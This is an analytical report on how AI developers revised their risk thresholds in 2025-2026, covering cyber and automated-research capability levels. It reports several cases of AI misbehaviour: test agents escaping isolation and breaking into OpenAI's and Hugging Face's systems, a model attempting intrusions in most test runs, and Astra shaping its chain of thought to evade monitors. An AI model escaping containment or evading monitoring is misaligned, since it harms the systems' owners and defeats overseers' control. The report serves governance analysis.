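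These changes are good evidence of competitive pressure. They don't show that developers favour the lucrative categories, because a competitor clause or the lack of a promise to pause loosens the rules for biology and coding alike. The effect might be uneven in practice, though this is still speculation. If rivals release strong coding agents sooner than models that help with pathogens, the competitor clauses will apply to coding first.

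On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for common capability thresholds across the industry, with developers proving that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The proposal is partly meant to keep cautious companies from suffering commercially, which suggests that caution can hurt a company's business.

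### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of what OpenAI lost by having no autonomy threshold. OpenAI was testing its models' cyber skills with reduced safeguards to see everything they could do. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

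The old threshold might not have prevented this. Escaping from a test environment isn't the same as a model stealing its own weights or supporting itself with money it earns, so the agents might not have counted as Critical under the 2023 definition. They would very probably have counted as High, since they came from a generation of models that can do serious programming work. The old rules required tighter security for a High model and barred OpenAI from selling it until safeguards reduced the risk, but they still allowed OpenAI to develop and test it.

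An autonomy threshold would have helped most with the misjudgement that left the model unmonitored. It would have required someone to test how well the model could act on its own and record the result, which might have revealed the mistake. However, the same people might have underestimated the model on that test too.

OpenAI had also described the danger in a legal document published two months before the incident. The document has three levels for loss of control, and the second includes reliably evading detection. OpenAI described most of these levels as exploratory, and a level is of little use until it has a test and a required response.

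The incident complicates the criticism about fine-tuned models, because the 2023 framework called for tests without safeguards. Such tests show more clearly what a model could do if misused, but they are also more dangerous to run. A stricter testing rule can increase the risk of an accident unless the developer also isolates and monitors its tests better.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber skills as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that most of the text dated from 2023 and, in OpenAI's view, no longer suited the systems it was building. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said the new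 measures were part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable, not solely a response to the break-in.

OpenAI applied the old threshold to Astra before replacing it, although rewriting a rule just as a model reaches the rule's highest level looks suspicious. Miranda Bogen, who directs an AI governance programme at the Center for Democracy & Technology, had warned in 2025 that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them.

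The measures that came with the announcement were also stricter than before, with more monitoring, better isolated test environments and fewer weaknesses for a model to exploit. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Outside experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. With annual revenue of about $40 billion, OpenAI earns $15 million in a little over three hours, so most of the cost must come from the engineering work, the extra monitoring and the delayed training.

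A day before the announcement, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cyber security, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff now handle the risks by subject.

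The original report connected the change with streamlining before OpenAI sells shares to the public. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke and the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar had also recently left. A reorganisation doesn't alter any threshold, and specialists may judge their own subjects better than a central team would. But the three subjects OpenAI listed are the three categories it tracks. The list leaves out autonomy and persuasion, which have no thresholds, and risks of that kind are the ones a central team would be most likely to pick up.

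OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by the end of November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage of a model's life, from isolated environments during research to protection against misuse after release, but doesn't replace the thresholds.

### Which way the categories moved

The table lists the revisions and a rough judgement of each category's commercial value. "Looser" means a developer removed a threshold or made the consequences of crossing it less automatic.

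| Revision | Direction | Commercial value of the category | Does it fit the revenue view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: replication trigger becomes a checkpoint | Looser | High for long software tasks, none for replication | Partly |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: deceptive alignment replaces autonomy | Unclear | High for agents | Unclear |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion removed | Looser | Moderate, mainly in marketing and sales | Partly |
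| OpenAI, April 2025: long-range autonomy loses its threshold | Looser | High | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025: replication loses its threshold | Looser | None | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025: nuclear and radiological weapons lose their threshold | Looser | None | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: harmful manipulation added | Stricter | High for an advertising company | No, unless safeguards cost almost nothing |
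| Meta, April 2026: loss of control added | Stricter | Potentially high | No |
| OpenAI, May 2026: manipulation and loss of control covered in a legal document | Slightly stricter | Moderate to high | No; the law explains it better |
| OpenAI, April 2025: fewer levels, narrower tests | Looser in all categories | All | No difference between categories |
| Competitor clauses at Anthropic (2024) and OpenAI (2025); Anthropic's promise to pause dropped (2026) | Looser in all categories | All | Competitive pressure, but no difference between categories |

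Only OpenAI's removal of its threshold for long-range autonomy fully fits the view that commercial value makes thresholds more lenient, and OpenAI dropped two categories with no commercial value in the same revision. A company could have removed them together to hide a commercial motive, but that explanation would fit any pattern of changes. Difficulty of measurement explains more of OpenAI's removals than commercial value does, and legal duties explain most of the additions.

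However, how well a risk can be measured depends partly on money, because developers choose which tests to fund, and a risk will stay hard to measure if nobody funds tests for it. If OpenAI develops good tests for long-range autonomy and still sets no threshold, the commercial explanation will be much stronger.

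## Cyber thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Cyber security is the hardest test of whether commercial value loosens thresholds, because finding software flaws for an attacker takes almost the same skill as checking a paying customer's code. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that the capabilities that help defenders find and fix flaws can also enable malicious actors. A strict cyber threshold could therefore interfere with coding tools and agents, which are among AI developers' most valuable products. Models also reached OpenAI's cyber thresholds in 2026, so we can compare what developers wrote with what they did.

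### The wording at three developers

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, Google DeepMind has one and Anthropic has none.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | No baseline |
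| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | No baseline |
| Google DeepMind, single level (September 2025) | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
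| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | No threshold, but a promise to keep assessing models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | No baseline |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 and 3.4 (February and July 2026) | No threshold | No baseline |

Anterola and colleagues compare these texts and think that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's definition depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much damage results. A model that can break into a moderately protected company by itself would reach OpenAI's High level. If criminals can already rent ordinary software that does much the same, though, the model might add too little harm to reach Google DeepMind's.

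The opposite can also happen. A model that greatly helped human hackers without automating their attacks would fall short of OpenAI's High level, but Google DeepMind's definition would probably cover it. So neither company's wording is stricter in every case.

Google DeepMind's wording shows no sign of favouring cyber security, the profitable category, since the company uses the same phrase about severe expected harm for biological and other weapons. The company still has to decide what counts as "sufficient" help and "severe" harm, and it could interpret these terms more leniently for cyber security than for biology without changing the wording.

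OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at the other two companies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls that level "extremely high", but also gives a reason not to worry much about misuse of models that customers can reach only through the developer's own servers. Small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is a reasonable argument for a high bar, although nobody can withdraw a stolen model, and some attacks spread within hours. It also can't justify a higher bar for cyber security than for biology, because the paper applies it to both.

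### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation and said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It added that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary by the time models had such skills, for example because defenders could use those skills too. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models and consider releasing advanced cyber capabilities in stages or to different tiers of customers. It said it aimed to settle on a threshold in a later version.

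The same document required stronger safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. One of Anthropic's reasons was that it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". This stated reason for treating the two categories differently doesn't depend on revenue, and Anthropic published it nine months before it dropped the cyber category.

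Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, left out cyber operations. Anthropic doesn't appear to have given a reason specific to cyber security. It said it wanted the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, by which it meant dangers such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Most cyber attacks fall far short of that, but an attack that shut down several countries' power grids or payment systems might not, so this general explanation is incomplete.

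The policy could still cover cyber attacks indirectly. Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate the work of large research teams, developers make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would include a catastrophe caused by a cyber attack. But a model could be excellent at hacking long before it could do the work of a large research team, and Anthropic's recommendations don't bind the company. Anthropic addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, in separate compliance documents.

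Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 without restoring the category, and version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold. Two of these revisions came in April, when Anthropic was restricting a model because of its cyber skills, so it is very unlikely to have overlooked the subject.

The timing supports the revenue view. Anthropic dropped its promise to work towards a cyber threshold about two months before it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that would very probably have fitted the description in version 2.2. But version 2.2 didn't require any particular safeguard for a model with those skills. The promise only committed Anthropic to making a decision, so keeping it would not in itself have prevented Anthropic from selling the model.

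### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a new model with strong cyber skills: GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, respectively. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cyber security, so its framework required safeguards against misuse before release. This had become fairly routine, since OpenAI had released its first model rated High in that area in February. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to meet.

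The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had both models attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. A model has to complete all 32 steps of the attack to succeed. Anterola and colleagues regard such simulations as the best public proxy for the skills that cyber thresholds describe, but not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

Mythos Preview did better, but accounts of the results differ. In these accounts, GPT-5.5 carried out two or three complete attacks in ten attempts, and Mythos Preview carried out three at first and six later. At three each, there is no difference. Even six against two is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the models were equally good and eight of their twenty attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would still get at least six of the eight about 8% of the time. It seems safe to say that Mythos Preview was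 at least as capable as GPT-5.5, and it was probably more capable.

Anthropic nevertheless restricted Mythos Preview more tightly. It offered the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Someone reading only the two companies' frameworks would have expected OpenAI's model to face the tighter restrictions.

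The lack of a threshold is therefore poor evidence that a developer will behave leniently. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any cybersecurity commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It chose not to, and probably gave up a good deal of revenue, at least for a while. It had mentioned staged release and tiered access as possibilities a year earlier, so Project Glasswing looks more planned than improvised.

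The limited release may also have had commercial motives, as a supporter of the revenue view could argue. Restricted access can be a product, a warning about a model can advertise it, and a very large model can be expensive to offer to everyone. But these motives would explain almost any cautious decision, and they don't show that Anthropic was being lenient.

The early access seems to have done good. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, over 33,000 of them rated critical or high severity, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic thinks the totals are too low because they cover only some of the partners. Anthropic itself found another 5,500 flaws by scanning open-source software.

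Still, without a written rule, even good conduct is harder for outsiders to judge or predict. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without safeguards, critics could have pointed to the published promise it had broken. With Mythos Preview, nobody outside Anthropic could say what level of skill had led to the restriction, whether the next model would be restricted too, or what would have to change before Anthropic could lift the restriction.

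### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI faced much greater pressure when applying a written rule to its next flagship model, Astra. On 1 September 2026, the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later, it began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra, with the most advanced cyber functions restricted.

OpenAI seems to have judged GPT-6 Astra's capabilities strictly. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the experts who supervised Astra's successful attacks on a browser and an operating system weren't allowed to give it any ideas. Astra first succeeded against a version of the browser without some of the usual protections, but it then adapted the attack to the standard release.

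Irregular, an outside security firm, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with the strongest protections), and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

OpenAI declared the threshold crossed, although its definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have argued that a browser and an operating system aren't "many" and cited Irregular's findings in support. Announcing that a model is very good at hacking can bring a developer some publicity, but this announcement also triggered the most demanding clause in the framework.

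That clause applies after a model reaches Critical. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when it released Astra.

#### Did the rule hold?

The dates and the delay to a valuable product support the view that the rule constrained OpenAI. On 7 August, OpenAI had only inconclusive evidence for a Critical rating, so it could have argued that the halt did not yet apply. It still paused work that didn't meet its new security requirements, and on 18 August it reported that a significant number of these tasks remained on hold. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had already put stricter controls in place and delayed the product.

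#### Did new safeguards meet it?

The rule requires a halt only "until" OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, so it sets a condition rather than a ban. On this reading, OpenAI spent August meeting the condition. Besides adding the monitoring described earlier, it isolated Astra's training environments and encrypted copies of the model. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. It also introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and a version that fails them can't be used internally.

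The safeguards for customers also seem substantial. OpenAI measured how often the ordinary version of Astra and Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders, completed cyber tasks.

| Task | Ordinary Astra | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a demonstration attack for a known flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
| Playing the attacker in an authorised security test | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Ordinary customers therefore get very little of the capability that made Astra Critical. Approved defenders get much more, but their access is also limited. Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

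OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that a model with no failures in such tests isn't necessarily reliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

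#### Did OpenAI read it generously?

On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it was continuing some Astra training and evaluation because that work met the stricter requirements, although "halt further development" would normally mean stopping all development. At that point, OpenAI had defined those requirements but had only started to implement them. It was also deciding what a Critical standard should be while the model that had to meet it was waiting for release.

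The framework requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it gives no number to check the answer against. The 2023 version was stricter on paper. Besides the limit on releases described earlier, it allowed further development of a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to High or below. Astra might have met both limits, but to release it, OpenAI would have had to claim publicly that its safeguards had lowered the risk by two levels, from Critical to Medium.

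OpenAI's own findings also give some reason to doubt the monitoring. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also monitors customers' agents while they work rather than checking their actions beforehand, so it accepts that a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes.

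OpenAI seems to have met the requirement for new safeguards but interpreted the requirement to halt leniently. There was a good reason for this unrelated to revenue, since a complete halt would also have stopped the training that made Astra better at refusing harmful requests. OpenAI also gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved tasks to the new environments. But it could have written an exception for safety work into the requirement in 2025, when it had no Critical model to release.

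Even if OpenAI was lenient with itself, we can't conclude that it was more lenient because the category was cyber security. The framework has the same halt clause for biology and AI self-improvement, but only a comparison with a Critical model in one of those categories would reveal a double standard. OpenAI hasn't had such a model.

The safeguards are evidence against a simple version of the revenue view because they can disrupt OpenAI's coding and agent business, which OpenAI would protect if that view were right. Axios reports that they may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks and work unrelated to cyber security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to Astra, the task stops. OpenAI plans to reduce these interruptions over time, and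 it matters whether it does this by making the monitors more accurate or more permissive.

OpenAI had originally described Critical as a level at which development might have to stop. But on 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's release, it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical-rated model built to find and exploit flaws, as Mehraj reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. These customers belong to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access programme for advanced security work such as developing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI planned to offer the model to every approved customer in the programme within weeks.

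That may be a sensible use of the threshold. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Anterola and colleagues also count restricted access as a way to reduce expected harm in their method for estimating it. But the size of the reduction depends on how well OpenAI checks its customers and how much it lets them do.

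### Anthropic's access tiers

Anthropic faced the same question in October 2026, when it merged Project Glasswing and its programme for checking cyber security customers into a single programme with three tiers. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with the safeguards for different levels of access, using ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations. The model attempted each operation five times, for 50 trials per level.

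| Access | Main additional uses | Who can get it | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | None | Any customer | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, open-source maintainers and some individual researchers | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Internal and government teams and testing firms, but not individuals | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
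| Specialized Access | Testing high-risk systems, such as power grids and flight software | A limited group of organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government | No figures | No figures |

The safeguards accounted for nearly all of the difference in results between the first two levels and Red Team Access. Without special access, Anthropic's system blocked every trial at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the model succeeded in all four trials that the system didn't block. With Red Team Access, nothing blocked the model, so it failed 16 trials because it lacked the skill to complete them.

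#### Safeguards that fit the need

These results look reasonable given each customer's work. A team that investigates break-ins has to study malicious software but rarely needs to carry out a complete attack, so Anthropic stopped 92% of the trials at that level. A red team simulates attacks to find weaknesses before a real attacker does, so the product would be useless to it if the filters stopped those simulations.

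The checks are also stricter for broader access. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, while a Red Team review may take weeks. Even approved red teams can test only systems they have permission to assess, and Anthropic still blocks in real time actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, including using ransomware. Universities, nonprofits and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access, although most are unlikely to be large customers.

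#### Restrictions eased for paying customers

A less charitable reading is that Anthropic had a valuable capability that few customers could use and found a way to sell it more widely. It expects many companies to qualify for Defense Access. At the Red Team level, Anthropic relies mainly on the customer's identity and promises, because the filters stopped none of the simulated attacks. These give little protection against a dishonest employee or a criminal who takes over an approved account. Members of Project Glasswing also move to the least restricted tier without a new review for the models they already use.

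The best evidence for this reading is a temporary exception to Anthropic's data storage rule. Anthropic requires customers in the programme to keep data so that it can look for misuse. But organisations that already had permission to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without storing anything could join before Anthropic had finished the system that would let them keep the data on their own servers. If monitoring is an important safeguard, Anthropic could have asked these customers to wait a few weeks for that system.

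The customers' needs explain the order of the tiers well, and commercial pressure may explain the exceptions. To tell these explanations apart more confidently, outsiders would need to know how many applicants Anthropic rejects, how often it withdraws access, and whether large customers get exceptions that small ones don't. Rejecting a wealthy applicant over poor security would be strong evidence that a developer was not putting revenue first.

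The missing threshold makes this harder to judge. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts when Irregular ran CyScenarioBench, the benchmark Anthropic used for its tiers. Opus 5.5 completed 68% of its trials with Red Team Access. The two companies may have used different settings, and this benchmark alone can't show that a model is Critical, since that level depends on attacks against hardened targets. But a model that can complete most of these operations would very probably count as High under OpenAI's definition, and OpenAI would then have to apply safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic blocks the same operations for ordinary customers, but could stop without breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy.

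## Thresholds for AI that does AI research

Automated AI research is a more direct test of the revenue view than cyber security, because safeguards would slow the developer's own work. In cyber security, a developer can reduce the commercial loss from safeguards by selling restricted access. That doesn't solve the problem here, because the people whose access matters most are the developer's own staff.

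A developer that wanted to protect this capability could set the threshold too high for any model to reach, interpret its measurements generously, or require little of itself once a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic has published enough since 2024 for outsiders to look for all three.

### Anthropic's changing line

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines increases in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so tripling each makes a ninefold scale-up.

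In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the lower level. The remaining threshold covered models that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. GovAI notes that Anthropic was already using this as its working definition of the higher level.

A model near the old lower level could be far from doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic could run thousands of copies of a junior researcher, but they would all need computers for their experiments, and somebody more senior would still have to choose which ones to run. Claude Opus 4.6 is probably an example. Anthropic had trouble ruling out the lower level for it that same month, but there is no sign that it was about to double the pace.

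A developer could also reach the two thresholds in the opposite order. By autumn 2026, AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research, mostly by assisting people rather than working alone. The pace of progress could therefore double before any model could fully replace even a junior researcher.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) replaced the historical comparison with a hypothetical one. Progress now had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, had to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers would also cross the threshold.

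Whether a developer near the February threshold was also near the April one depends on how fast research would have progressed without AI. Suppose that progress from 2018 to 2024 averaged 10 points a year on some index, so the February threshold was 20 points a year. If more staff and computers would have raised progress to 13 points a year without AI, the April threshold was 26. If the easy discoveries had run out and progress without AI would have slowed to 8 points a year, the April threshold was only 16.

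Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, now also requires the pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. In the example with 8 points, if that fastest pace was 12 points a year, the April wording required 16 points and the July wording requires 24. A developer exactly at the old threshold would be a third short of the new one.

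Anthropic also changed how likely further acceleration must be. In April, it was enough that a continuing trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but since July this has had to seem likely. Both July changes make the threshold more lenient.

Anthropic explains the July revision with a case that had come up in discussion, in which overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. It decided that this case should not meet the threshold, because the forces slowing research might keep offsetting the help from AI, and the trend would then continue rather than accelerate. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

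The explanation makes sense if the danger is runaway progress, but less so if the danger is that people lose track of how their models are built, which could also happen at a steady pace. Anthropic covers part of that second danger under its separate threshold for misaligned systems, but a company can lose oversight even if none of its models are misaligned.

### OpenAI's lines are further away

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it enables a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from its model o1 to its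 model o3, made in four weeks.

Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of progress to double, while this part of OpenAI's Critical definition requires progress five times as fast. The wait for confirmation also matters, because three months at five times the normal speed would contain 15 months of ordinary progress. The other part of the definition is meant to give an earlier warning, but it requires a superhuman research scientist, which is a very high bar.

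In September 2026, OpenAI said it had an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work. This is consistent with OpenAI not having rated any model, including Astra, as Critical for self-improvement.

The announcement is less informative about the High level, because OpenAI describes the intern by the tasks it can finish and the High level by its effect on every researcher. An intern that finishes a three-day task overnight could be worth more than a mid-career engineer to someone who runs ten copies at once, but much less to someone who has to spend two days checking the result.

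OpenAI is also deliberately working towards more automation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI wants a model by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment research. OpenAI can train a model to refuse dangerous cyber security requests while keeping most of the model's commercial value, but it would have no use for a research model that refused to do research.

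### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

Anthropic's first attempt to show that it was below the threshold was weak. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the sample size, the wording and the limited choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

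The miscounted answer is a small mistake, but it made the model look further from the threshold, as we would expect if commercial pressure affected how Anthropic read its evidence. But a single error could easily be an accident.

In its August risk report, which covered models as of 15 July, Anthropic again concluded that it was below the threshold. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic was less confident this time because its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements in its models. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

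METR had access to the private version of the report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the line. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

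The result was so close that the July revision could have determined whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. If Anthropic measured the 1.97 against its fastest earlier pace, and that pace was only 2% above what it expected without AI, the acceleration would have been slightly more than double under the April wording. The other conditions might still have kept Anthropic below the threshold. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, although it thought AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued.

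#### METR's investigation

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. It found that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Based on benchmark scores, the pace was an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders who tested only public models could have concluded in good faith that the pace had hardly changed.

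METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, as Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports.

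These estimates don't quite add up to a doubling caused by AI. If progress is P times as fast as before, and AI accounts for a share a of the increase, then progress without AI would be

1 + (1 − a) × (P − 1)

times as fast as before. The table uses METR's central estimate and the ends of its range, with a set at 80% throughout.

| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI | Current pace divided by pace without AI |
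|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

On this simple reading, only the top of METR's range crosses the threshold. But Anthropic's models were already helping somewhat before October 2025, so the true pace without AI may have been lower, which would raise all three ratios. thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the investigation that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Informed people can reasonably disagree, because the answer depends on estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

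#### Why larger figures don't settle it

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work. The threshold concerns the speed of progress, not the share of work. If Claude did this 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.

The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If a twelvefold speed-up applied to 55% of the work, and the rest took as long as before, research overall would go about twice as fast. Their estimate may also be too high. A comment in a LessWrong discussion started by wunan cites an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

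### A threshold met by expectation

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and filing documents with the American regulator. According to Zinner, who quotes the filings, Anthropic warned on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and announced on 10 November that it had. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

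The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic counts expected doublings as well as observed ones. The August conclusion can also be correct, since it was about earlier models.

The word "expect" makes the threshold stricter. Benchmarks show acceleration only after developers have built the faster-improving models, so a company that waited for proof would apply its safeguards late. Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

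However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't revealed which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This could be a safety concern, a commercial one or both.

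The declaration is evidence that Anthropic does not always read its results leniently. It could have waited for data from the next model, and it had a cautious system card to point to. But a company that sells shares has a good commercial reason to be candid, because it can be sued for leaving an important fact out of its prospectus. Some investors would also have welcomed the news that AI was about to double the pace of Anthropic's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

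### What a crossing requires

A strict line is lenient in effect if little happens after a model crosses it, so the consequences matter as much as the wording.

| Rule | Where the line is | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025, lower level | Replacing an entry-level remote researcher | Protect the weights against non-state thieves; make a written case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
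| Anthropic, May 2025, higher level | Dramatic acceleration | Protect the weights against states, at minimum; probably make a similar written case |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Doubling the pace of progress, or replacing all research staff | Pursue ambitious security research; log and analyse all critical AI development; assess alignment; improve its own attacks on its safeguards; publish the findings with outside review |
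| OpenAI, High | A mid-career assistant for every researcher | Protect the weights |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or progress five times as fast | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration has stayed roughly the same since 2025, but crossing it now commits the company to much less. The 2025 policy required model weights to be secure enough to resist theft by a state before Anthropic could continue. The current policy includes similar security only in its non-binding recommendations for the industry, along with controls on staff that even the chief executive could not bypass.

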